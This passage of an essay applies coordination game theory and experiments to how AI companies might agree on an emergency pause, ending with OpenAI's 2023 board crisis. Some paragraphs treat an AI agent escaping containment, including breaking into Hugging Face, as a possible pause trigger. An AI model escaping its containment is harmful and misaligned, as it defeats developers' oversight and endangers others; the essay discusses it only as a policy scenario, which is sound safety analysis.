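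Rubinstein noted that no one would expect people to behave this way. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, traces this result to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. If Joanna thinks it likely enough that Lizzi would go to B after a few messages without following the whole chain of reasoning, the argument fails and both can go to B. This is a good reason to doubt that real companies would ignore 17 confirmations. But step 3 doesn't depend on a long chain of reasoning, because someone who was promised an answer and hasn't received one has a real reason to hesitate.

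### How much shared confidence is enough?

In 1989, the year Rubinstein published his game, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet found a more useful substitute for common knowledge than a long list of confirmations. Their substitute, called common p-belief, requires a minimum level of confidence, p, instead of certainty. If p is 0.9, for example, each party must be at least 90% sure of the fact, at least 90% sure that all the others are that sure, and so on. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) later extended the idea to more general kinds of information. If a joint action is an equilibrium under common knowledge, and each party would be strictly worse off by deviating, it remains an equilibrium under common p-belief for some p below 1.

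In the restaurant example, suppose Lizzi's computer sends one email when the chef is at B, and Joanna's computer never replies. If the email arrives, Joanna is certain that the chef is at B. Lizzi is certain too, and is 99% sure that Joanna knows. The chef's location is then common 0.99-belief, well above the 2/3 they need. Lizzi can go to B whenever her computer sends the email, and Joanna can go whenever hers receives it. When the chef is at B, they will meet there 99% of the time.

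So they do better with one message than with an endless exchange of confirmations. A missing reply would make Lizzi less confident if she were expecting one, but when no replies are planned, she stays 99% confident. It is still an equilibrium for both to always go to A, so the single email makes a good dinner possible but doesn't guarantee it. Companies' emergency procedures therefore shouldn't make the sender wait for every recipient to acknowledge a warning. A call on which everyone can hear everyone else is even better.

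Delays can prevent joint action even if every message arrives. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, a message takes either no time or a few seconds, with equal probability, and the generals' clocks are not synchronised. A second of attacking alone does far more harm than a second of attacking together does good. Each general therefore waits until he is confident that the other has started, and neither ever starts. Companies do have synchronised clocks, so they could avoid this problem by setting an exact time for a pause to begin, instead of each pausing when it receives a message.

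It also matters who talks to whom. In a model by Michael Chwe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a revolt, people know only how willing their own contacts are to join. The same model can describe four companies, each willing to pause only if at least three of the four do, including itself. If the companies form a ring and each talks only to its two neighbors, then each knows that three companies are willing, which is the number needed for a pause.

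But none of them pauses. The first company can't see whether the third is willing. If the third were unwilling, the second would know of only two willing companies, itself and the first, and would hold back. The fourth would do the same. The first company might then pause alone, so it doesn't pause, and the others reason the same way.

Now suppose the first three companies all talk to one another and the fourth talks only to one of them. There are still four links, but the first three can pause because each knows that all three are willing and that the other two know it too. A small group that shares everything can start a pause when a looser network with the same number of links can't. Information also has to reach the right people inside each company, and in 2026 some of it did not reach OpenAI's own responders.

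### When everyone sees something slightly different

In a real emergency, each company would have its own test results and its own view of the danger, whereas the parties discussed so far have agreed about the facts and worried about messages. Economists study such situations with global games, in which each party receives a slightly different signal about the same conditions. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993.

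*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains a basic example in which two parties each decide whether to join a project. A party that joins gets θ if the other joins too and θ − 1 if it doesn't. A party that stays out gets 0. If θ is above 1, joining is best whatever the other party does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is best. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both parties know it exactly, both joining and both staying out are equilibria.

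Suppose instead that each party sees θ with a typical error of about 0.1. A party with a reading below 0 stays out. A party with a reading of 0.05 would gain a little if the other were certain to join, but the other may well have a reading below 0 and stay out, so joining isn't worth the risk. Only readings above about 0.15 could justify joining. But each party can work out that the other will stay out below about 0.15, which raises the minimum to about 0.25. Repeating this reasoning raises it to about 0.31, and eventually to 0.5.

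The same reasoning also works downward from high readings. A party with a reading above 1 always joins, so joining is also worthwhile at readings slightly below 1, and repeating this step lowers the cutoff to 0.5. Only one equilibrium is left, in which each party joins if its reading is above 0.5. Both would gain from joining together whenever θ is above 0, so they miss out on that gain when θ is between 0 and 0.5. More accurate readings don't solve this, because the cutoff stays at 0.5 however small the errors are.

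A party whose reading is at the cutoff thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees an even chance that the other will join. The earlier company, which had no idea what its rival would do, assumed even odds, whereas here they follow from the small differences in what the parties see.

The same idea gives a simple rule for many parties. Suppose each participant in a joint action gains 1 if it succeeds, and gives up c whether it succeeds or not. The action succeeds if at least a share s of the parties join. The required share depends on conditions that each party sees slightly differently, such as how much governments already support a pause.

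A party whose reading is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how its reading ranks among the others. The parties with more encouraging readings will join, and from its point of view their share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability that at least a share s of the parties join is therefore 1 − s. On average, a party gains 1 − s by joining and gives up c, so joining is worthwhile only if 1 − s is at least c. Joint action therefore occurs only when s is at most 1 − c.

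Suppose each party that joins gives up something worth 40% of the benefit of success, so c is 0.4. The parties then act together only if success needs no more than 60% of them. If it needs 70%, a party at the cutoff sees a 30% chance of success, which is below c, so it stays out and so do the others. Yet if everyone had joined, each would have been better off by 60% of the benefit. Lowering c to 0.1 would let them succeed at anything that needs up to 90% of them. If c is 0.8, the limit is 20%.

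Morris and Shin derived the rule for speculators who attack a currency, and some of its assumptions fit speculators better than AI developers. The rule assumes many small parties with the same payoffs, who all choose at once. They start with only vague beliefs about the conditions, and their own readings are accurate by comparison. The rule also assumes that joining becomes more attractive as more others join, and that there are some conditions under which everyone would join regardless of what others do and some under which nobody would.

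A small group of companies can bear a somewhat higher cost than the rule for many small parties implies, because each company counts toward the number needed. If four of five companies must join, a company at the cutoff needs at least three of the other four. The number of others who join is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the chance that enough join is 40%, and the companies can bear a cost of up to 0.4. The rule would allow only 0.2. If all five must join, the limit is 0.2.

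A more serious problem is that the rule assumes only those who join receive the benefit. A company that keeps training while its rivals pause may also gain some of the added safety. If everyone receives the whole benefit, joining is worthwhile only when it makes the difference between success and failure. With many small parties it almost never would, so nobody would join. The rule therefore overestimates the chance of a pause unless companies can withhold some of the benefits from those that stay out.

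Talking beforehand may help, but that also depends on what the parties want. Morris and Shin consider two parties who can tell each other their readings before choosing. If a party that stays out gains nothing from the other joining, both can report honestly and join whenever that is good for them. If each wants the other to join whatever it does itself, each has a reason to exaggerate, so they won't be fully honest. AI developers seem closer to the second case, since a company gains when its rival slows down. Rivals may reasonably discount a company's warning about a shared danger unless they can check the evidence.

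Repeated chances to act also complicate the prediction. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) finds that there can again be several equilibria if parties can try more than once and learn from earlier failures. The 1 − c rule is best used to see which changes would make joint action easier, rather than to predict what five specific companies would do on a given day.

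### Why public news counts for more

A public signal is information that each party receives and can see the others receive. It can change behaviour more than private information of the same accuracy, because each party uses it to judge both the danger and what the others will do.

Morris and Shin add a public signal to the example in which the payoff from joining is θ or θ − 1. Suppose the public signal and each party's private signal are equally accurate, with a typical error of 0.5. If parties cared only about θ, a private signal that was 0.1 better would offset a public signal that was 0.1 worse. But by their formula, an undecided party would need its private signal to be about 0.47 better. The public signal counts for nearly five times as much as its accuracy justifies, because a worse public signal also makes everyone else less likely to join.

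If the public signal is much more accurate than the private ones, there can be two equilibria, as there were when everyone knew θ exactly. In the example, this happens if the typical error of the public signal falls to 0.25. A very clear public warning can therefore make a joint pause possible where private evidence would have led every company to keep going. But the companies could also all read the warning and keep going because they expect the others to.

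Advertising offers some indirect evidence that people value publicity for this reason. Chwe found that advertisers paid more per viewer to reach very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, when they sold products that people prefer when others use them too. A computer buyer, for example, wants to know that other people have seen the same advertisement. Makers of products such as batteries had no similar reason to pay extra.

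A false public signal is dangerous because it can move every company at once. When companies judge the danger separately, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and one badly misled company cannot start a pause alone. But if a government agency wrongly announces an emergency, all the companies make the same mistake together, and each takes the others' reactions as a reason to follow. A false reassurance can do just as much harm by persuading a worried company that nobody else will stop.

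A public signal can influence what people do even if it contains no information. Fehr and Heinemann ran an experiment in which participants saw random signals unrelated to their payoffs. When the signals were public and easy to notice, groups used them to coordinate. Private signals could have a similar effect if they were closely correlated, although in theory people should ignore them. Companies might likewise act on a rumour even if everyone had reason to doubt it.

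### What happens in experiments

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared public and private information. Groups of 15 people repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough of the group chose it. The risky option was worth between 10 and 90 points, and the higher its value, the fewer people it needed. In some sessions everyone saw the exact value, and in others each person saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10 points.

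The results of the two versions differed surprisingly little. In both, people tended to take the risk when the value was above some threshold. The thresholds were closer to the one that global games theory predicts when information was private. People took the risk somewhat more often with public information, which moved them towards the best outcome for the group. Their behaviour was about equally predictable in both versions, so public information didn't cause the instability that one might expect from two equilibria.

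The result is encouraging for using the theory, but it weakens the case that publicity alone transforms behaviour. The public version also gave people more accurate information, so even the small difference may not be entirely due to publicity. In *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2014) separated these effects by giving people public and private hints of equal precision. People who were trying to match both the true conditions and each other's choices gave more weight to the public hint, but less than the theory predicts.

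Publicity mattered more in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), a study by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker. Its four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one, each participant played a baker who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or make hot dog buns. Making buns earned more, but only if a butcher decided to make hot dogs on the same day.

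Some bakers heard that day's hot dog price from a messenger and didn't know whether the butcher had heard it. Only about 10% of them made buns, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. Others also learned that the butcher knew the price, and some of these learned that the butcher knew they knew it. In both situations, just under half made buns. Bakers who heard the price over a public loudspeaker were the most willing to risk making buns.

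The extra layer of knowledge made little difference, which suggests that people don't work through a long chain of beliefs the way Lizzi and Joanna do. They seem to recognise a public event as a different kind of situation. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) tested this by asking people about characters who witnessed an event such as a car crash. When two characters saw the crash together, participants were on average 76% confident in statements with two layers of belief about belief, and 73% confident in statements with six.

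People also made mistakes in both directions. When the event was public, 63% of participants agreed that beliefs of any depth were justified, but 23% also agreed when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. Someone who makes the second mistake in an emergency may wrongly assume that a rival already understands the danger and is about to stop.

### The smoke-filled room and the missing fire alarm

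People who see the same warning may not agree on what it means. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Male students at Columbia University were filling in questionnaires when smoke began to enter the room through a vent. The researchers waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only one in ten did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and someone reported the smoke in only three of them. If each student had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups.

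There were few groups, but the difference is large. All three students could see the smoke and see that the others saw it, so its presence was common knowledge. But each was probably trying to look calm while checking whether anyone else was worried, and the others' calm faces made the smoke seem harmless. Students who didn't report it said afterwards they had taken it for something like steam or vapour from the air conditioning. A group of companies could likewise dismiss an ambiguous test result if each took its rivals' continued training as a sign that they had looked into the danger and found nothing.

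Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, built on the experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Its main effect is to make it common knowledge that people can leave without looking foolish. He expects no comparable event before AGI arrives, because after each advance respectable people will still be able to say that AGI is far away. He concludes that anyone waiting for an unmistakable signal will wait too long.

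Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which even the people closest to a breakthrough didn't expect it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases show that experts can be badly wrong, but because Yudkowsky chose them for being surprising, they don't show how often experts foresee a breakthrough or expect one that never arrives.

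Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She accepts that groups can be slow to react to danger, but doubts that they need a single alarm to act. People have often responded to large and uncertain threats, such as climate change, without one. Fear of embarrassment can also fade gradually, as each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. She thinks people can create partial alarms and get better at discussing uncertain risks, and should do so rather than wait for one decisive event.

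They disagree partly about why groups fail to act. Permission to speak may be enough if people stay quiet mainly because they are embarrassed, but they also need better evidence if others' calm has convinced them there is no danger. The smoke experiment can't separate these explanations well, since the students' own accounts may be excuses they made up afterwards.

Events since then give Grace some support. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement didn't need a decisive event to see how many colleagues shared their concern. But the statement set no date or test result at which anyone had to stop. OpenAI's announcement in September that Astra had reached its Critical threshold was a clearer alarm, and every rival could see it. People who hear a fire alarm in an office have usually practised leaving the building, but only OpenAI's own policy specified any response to this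 alarm.

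## What do parties settle on when there is no time to negotiate?

Office workers who have never practised a fire drill may still gather on the same pavement, because each goes where the others seem likely to go. Companies facing a shared emergency without an agreed plan would have to make similar guesses. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains how such guesses can succeed. People look for a focal point, an option they expect each other to choose because it stands out.

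### The obvious place to meet

In Schelling's best-known puzzle, two people have to meet in New York on a given day without having arranged a place or time, and they can't contact each other. Most of the people he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He suspected that the station was popular because he had asked people in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive there. A focal point depends on what the people have in common, and it doesn't have to be the most convenient place.

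People can coordinate better on a unique option than on one that is merely prominent. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner. The 11 who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people choose differently when they need to match someone else's choice. According to figures that Rasmusen reports, only 6% wrote 25 December when asked to write down any day of the year, but 44% did when they were paid for giving the same answer as someone else. Two strangers would therefore both choose Christmas less than 1% of the time in the first case and about 19% of the time in the second.

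People are worse at coordinating without talking when several options are famous. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered students $5 for making the same choice as a partner. When the options were two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, only 22% did. With Shanghai in place of Tianjin, 38% chose the city. Most students could identify the odd one out when asked, but with famous names on the list, most didn't think to use it.

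AI companies have a similar problem, because they have several prominent thresholds and none is the obvious choice for everyone. OpenAI has its Critical threshold, Google DeepMind has its Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic has a definition based on replacing its own researchers.

### Why some limits hold

Schelling applied the same idea to enemies who want to keep a war from growing. During the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas in battle against each other, though they had no detailed agreement about it. Both sides could understand a rule of "no gas" without discussing it. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might have suited both sides better, but each would have had to guess how much gas the other thought was allowed, where and against whom.

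For the same reason, he thought a ban on all nuclear weapons would hold better than a limit on their size. A small nuclear weapon may do little more damage than a large conventional one, but there is no obvious size at which to stop. In the Korean War, both sides could recognise a river, a coastline or the 38th parallel as a stopping place. The parallel has no military value in itself, but everyone knew where it was.

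A limit also has to make clear to the other side where a retreat will end. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has demanded 60% can fall back to 50% and hold there, but one who falls back to 49% seems likely to keep retreating. At a focal point, a party can at least defend its position by asking, "If not here, where?" If someone crosses the limit, the parties may not find another in time, so each has a reason to respect even a limit it dislikes.

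He tested this with a puzzle in which two commanders each had to draw a boundary on a map, and their troops would fight unless the boundaries matched. About two-thirds of participants drew the boundary along the river. The 15 people who didn't produced 14 different lines, so only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a battle.

The wartime cases are less conclusive than the puzzles. Fear of retaliation could also explain why Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other. Japan did use gas against Chinese troops, who had little ability to retaliate with gas. Schelling did not think his analysis showed how likely enemies are to settle on a limit. It is more useful for predicting where the limit will be if they settle on one.

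Extra detail can make a focal point less obvious. In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill without talking. Most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most people on both sides switched to an equal split. The facts were relevant, but they made proportional shares stand out less. Similarly, a safety policy with many qualified thresholds may describe the danger more accurately than a simple rule but be harder for several companies to act on at the same moment.

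Parties that have time to talk may still have to guess. Suppose two parties must agree by midnight and each needs a minute to change its offer. At 11:59, each makes a final offer that the other can't answer, so each must guess what the other will offer. If one outcome is the obvious guess, the party that prefers it can refuse to agree to anything else before then. Two companies negotiating a pause before a training run begins could face the same problem, although in practice one can often move later than the other.

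### When the obvious choice costs one side more

Schelling believed that people would accept a focal point even if it favoured somebody else, because matching mattered more to them than getting the larger share. In one of his games, two players won money only if both said "heads" or both said "tails". Heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails did the reverse. About 70% of the players in each role chose heads, although the second players would have earned more from tails.

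Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that this agreement is fragile. They asked people to imagine meeting a partner at either the famous Sears Tower or another Chicago skyscraper. When both players would receive $100 wherever they met, 90% chose the Sears Tower, which gives two random players an 82% chance of meeting. In another version, one player would get $101 for meeting at one building and $100 at the other, and the partner would get the reverse. Only 60% then chose the tower. If both sides chose it at that rate, they would meet about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

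The fall is surprising because a dollar is so little money. To investigate it, van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, had 142 students play similar games for real money in teams of two. Each student had to persuade a teammate in writing, which revealed their reasoning. With equal payoffs, students often asked which choice would work for everybody and picked the one that stood out. With unequal payoffs, most thought first about the money and assumed that an unsophisticated opponent would choose the larger amount.

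That assumption leads to circular reasoning. If Ana expects Ben to insist on his favourite, she should give in. But if Ben expects Ana to insist on hers, he gives in too, and they again choose different options. One student thought the other team would give in over four cents, so it was safe to choose the option that paid the student's own team more. The other team could easily have thought the same.

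Higher stakes don't make people set such differences aside either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger payments strengthened focal points when both players earned the same amount, but didn't affect how often players matched when their earnings differed. Companies might therefore keep arguing about who loses more even in a serious AI emergency.

Players coordinate somewhat better when one option stands out more. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, had 210 people choose a slice of a pie with one red slice and the rest white. Each person saw pies with two, three, seven or eleven slices. In the most unequal version of the main game, the red slice paid one player 15 and the other 6, while one white slice reversed those amounts. The share choosing red rose from 54% with two slices to 72% with eleven. But the chance that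 two players would match rose only from 49% to 57%, compared with 58% to 85% when payoffs were equal.

In a second experiment, 98 people each saw all four kinds of pie. They chose red more often overall, and the number of slices no longer made a clear difference. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that people who recognised the red slice as a solution on one pie then used it on the others. If they are right, companies that had used a line in exercises would be more likely to think of it in an emergency, even if it did not stand out much that day.

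The players in all these games had only a small payment at stake and couldn't speak to their partners. Companies have more information and more ways to compensate each other, but the differences between them are also far larger than a dollar in a hundred.

### When one holdout spoils the result

Agreeing on where to stop doesn't guarantee that everybody will stop. In a weakest-link game, the result depends on whoever does least. For example, if one company keeps training a dangerous model, everyone else's pause is pointless. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil first studied such games in the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990).

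Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a version in which each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person earned 90 cents if everyone chose 7, and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 lost 30 cents if anyone else chose 1. Each extra step of effort cost 10 cents and brought in 20 cents only if everyone else chose at least that level.

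A step up is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others will match it is above 50%. With one partner, a player needs to be just over 50% sure that the partner will match. If the others decide independently, a player in a group of five needs to be about 84% sure of each of the other four, and a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each.

The experiments show the same steep decline. Weber combined results from several studies after five rounds of play:

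| Group size | Groups | Reached the best outcome | Fell to the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Everyone in these games would have preferred the best outcome, and nobody could gain by cheating once the group had reached it. The groups failed because each person worried about the most cautious member. Groups that fell to the lowest level of effort could not recover. Myung and Romero (2013) note that coordination in such experiments typically gets harder as the group grows and as effort becomes more expensive.

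Large groups did better if they started small. Weber began with two people and added others on a schedule that everyone knew, until the group had 12 members. When newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds, several groups kept their effort above the minimum, and some kept it at 7. No group did so if it began with 12 members or if its newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results. Two companies that had already kept a pause together might therefore be a better starting point than five making their first attempt in an emergency.

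The weakest-link game is too pessimistic if a partial pause still reduces the danger. If four of five companies stop, a disaster may be less likely, and the world may have more time to prepare for one. The game fits best when a single company could cause the harm the others are trying to prevent.

### Who should speak first?

Even a short message can change these results, but which kind works best depends on the problem. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested free, non-binding messages between pairs of players. Each player chose between a safe option and a better one that paid only if both chose it. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could.

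In a 1989 experiment, two players wanted to match but preferred different options. Without messages, pairs matched about half the time. When only one player sent a message, they matched well over nine times in ten, because the sender named their favourite and the receiver went along with it. When both players sent messages, they often named different options and matched only slightly more often than pairs without messages.

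AI companies need to choose a line and be reassured that everyone will respect it. Choosing is easier if one party proposes the line, and reassurance is easier if everyone speaks. A government official could name the line at the start of a call and then ask each company whether it will stop there, so that everyone on the call hears the answers at once.

A proposal may work even if nobody has answered it. In one of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same letter, but each had a different favourite. One player proposed R before the organiser banned further talk. Of the 17 people tested, 13 chose R, the only letter anyone had suggested, and most of those 13 were on the side that hadn't proposed it. A developer that publicly names the event at which it would stop could influence its rivals in the same way, but only until another developer names a different event.

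Messages are less dependable in large groups. Weber reports that coordination remained difficult there even when people could communicate, though communication helped small ones.

Most of these experiments prevented people from communicating but let them think for as long as they liked, so they don't show how time pressure affects coordination. In *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (2019), Marianna Belloc and colleagues varied the time limit in an assurance game. People who had to decide quickly were somewhat more likely to take the cooperative risk than those with no time limit. This is mildly encouraging, but they were individuals playing a simple game, while a company under time pressure also has to work out what happened and get several people to approve a decision.

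### A shared disaster with an unknown threshold

In the experiments so far, people who failed to coordinate only earned less. Manfred Milinski and colleagues added the risk of a simulated disaster in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each member of a six-person group received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

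Each player's equal share of the target was €20. In some groups, players had a 90% chance of losing everything if their group missed the target. A player who paid nothing in a failing group could then expect to keep €4, compared with €20 for a player who paid a fair share in a successful one. Even so, five of these ten groups missed the target, though they came close. When the chance of loss was 50%, both players could expect to keep €20, and one group in ten succeeded. When it was 10%, the player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, and no group succeeded.

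A severe and obvious danger helps parties coordinate, but it isn't enough. Each player had a reason to wait for others to pay, because anyone who paid less kept more if the group still succeeded. A company has the same incentive to train for an extra week while its rivals pause.

Those groups knew exactly how much they needed. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't. Groups of ten could discuss targets through non-binding proposals and pledges before contributing. When they knew that 150 units would prevent a disaster, most groups contributed enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions fell sharply, and most groups gave less than 100, the lowest amount that might have worked. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference.

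In a simplified example, ten people can give tokens that cost €1 each, and every person will lose €15 if the group gives too few. If they know that the group needs 100 tokens and nine of them have given ten each, the last person can spend €10 to avoid a certain loss of €15, so everyone giving ten is an equilibrium.

If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, each additional token within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the giver and €1.50 to the group, but the token costs €1. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody has a selfish reason to give, whatever the others do.

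In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation could recover if the range of possible thresholds became narrow enough. AI developers are probably far from a range that narrow, because they disagree about how dangerous their models are, and OpenAI accepts that its own tests can't prove that a model has reached a threshold. A rule of stopping just short of real danger is therefore a poor basis for a joint pause.

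Companies could instead agree on a line that everyone can recognise, even if it is far from the true threshold. But the line wouldn't restore the incentives by itself. In the experiments, groups that missed a known threshold suffered the disaster, whereas a company that crosses an arbitrary line may suffer nothing, so someone would have to penalise companies that cross it.

### Which line could AI companies settle on?

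In a sudden emergency, parties could plausibly settle on at least four lines: a model failing a capability test, a limit on the computing power used in training, an agent escaping from containment, or a full stop to training. The best line would be visible to rivals, different in kind from its alternatives, and about equally burdensome for every company. None of the four does well on all three criteria.

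| Line | Can rivals see it? | Is it distinct in kind? | Who bears most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed capability test | Only if the developer reports the result | Partly, because each developer sets its own pass mark | The developer with the most advanced model |
| Compute limit | Partly, through chips and electricity use | No, but a round number can stand out | The developer planning the largest run |
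| Escape from containment | Sometimes, especially if the agent reaches another organisation | Mostly, though escapes vary in seriousness | The developer whose agent escaped, if it alone must stop |
| Full stop to training | Partly, because the same chips can also serve customers | Yes | Developers that are behind or in the middle of a run |

A failed test can be an ambiguous signal because the score usually lies on a continuous scale, and the developer chooses when to run the test and what counts as failure. OpenAI suspected that Astra was over its threshold weeks before it announced a firmer finding, so a rival that had promised to stop when OpenAI did wouldn't have known which date to use. Failure would be much easier to recognise on a common test with a published pass mark, but companies would have to agree on the test and the mark beforehand.

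Compute limits are easier to measure, but any particular limit is harder to justify. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ in its definition of a frontier model. Either number could be an obvious one to settle on if it were the only one. Better algorithms also let a company do more with the same computing power, so the danger at a fixed limit keeps changing. For these reasons, compute limits seem better suited to pacing development over months than to a decision made in an afternoon.

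An escape comes closest to Schelling's difference in kind, since an agent is either inside the system it was meant to stay in or outside it. One weakness is that escapes vary in seriousness. An agent that briefly reaches the internet through a configuration error is much less alarming than one that breaks into Hugging Face. But an escape is easy to describe, and outsiders may discover it without the developer's help. The greater weakness is that rivals can blame the developer's poor security and deny that their own models pose the same danger.

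A full stop to training is the nearest equivalent of "no gas", because nobody has to work out which models, how much computing power or what kind of research it allows. But it is expensive, and it keeps companies in their current order, which suits the leader most. A company close to overtaking a rival might refuse a full stop and propose a compute limit instead, because that would slow the leader more. The leader would probably prefer the stop, and the skyscraper game suggests that people coordinate badly when their interests differ, even by only a dollar.

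Of the four lines, a failed test or an escape can serve as a trigger for action, while a compute limit or a full stop is the action itself. Companies need to settle on both a trigger and an action. If they have only hours to decide and no prior agreement, the most recognisable combination is probably a serious escape followed by a full stop to new training. A short stop that is the same for every company, for instance until the same time one week later, would also limit how much any of them could lose.

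That combination would miss some serious dangers. A model could give people dangerous help with a weapon, or become capable of automating AI research, without leaving its test environment. By the time a model escapes, it may also be too late to prevent harm. For those dangers, companies would have to rely on capability tests, which are the hardest of the four lines to recognise without prior agreement.

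## How were the AI emergencies of 2023 to 2026 handled?

Three times between 2023 and 2026, people responsible for a single AI company had to act on partial information, and the outcome depended on others who knew even less. Rival companies have not yet had to agree in an afternoon on a point at which they would all stop. The first of the three cases concerned a chief executive rather than a dangerous model, but it is still the clearest test of whether a board can use its powers over a frontier developer.

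### OpenAI's board, November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat. The six directors were Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president and chair), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders had enough votes to remove Altman.

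Toner gave their reasons on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had misinformed it several times about the company's safety processes. In October 2023, two executives told directors that they did not trust him and supplied screenshots. The four directors told almost nobody their plan because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

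On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had learned of the plan the night before and became interim chief executive. Microsoft reportedly heard about a minute before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

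The secrecy prevented Altman from organising against the decision beforehand, but it also left about 770 employees with no evidence for judging the decision. The announcement described no incident. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety or security practices. Employees who might have sided with the board over a safety failure had now heard from a senior executive that this was not the reason. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

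Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

In an open letter that appeared on Monday, employees demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to all of them. About 505 employees, roughly two-thirds of the staff, had signed the letter when journalists published it that morning. By night more than 700 had signed, about nine in ten. They included Murati and Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

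The letter didn't change the board's legal powers, and the other three remaining directors could still outvote Sutskever and keep Shear. Until Monday, they could hope that the anger would fade and most employees would work for whoever was in charge. But once 700 people had signed, keeping Shear risked leaving OpenAI with almost no staff. Sutskever testified that the directors had also discussed a merger with Anthropic over the weekend, but OpenAI would have had much less to offer a partner if its researchers were about to join Microsoft.

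The running count also mattered to the employees. Someone who resigns alone gives up a salary and shares, with little effect on the company. Each new signature made the threat more likely to work, and everyone could see the others signing, which brought the group close to common knowledge. Microsoft's offer reduced what employees stood to lose by joining in. In the model of joint action described earlier, a group whose members have less to lose can succeed even when success requires nearly everyone.

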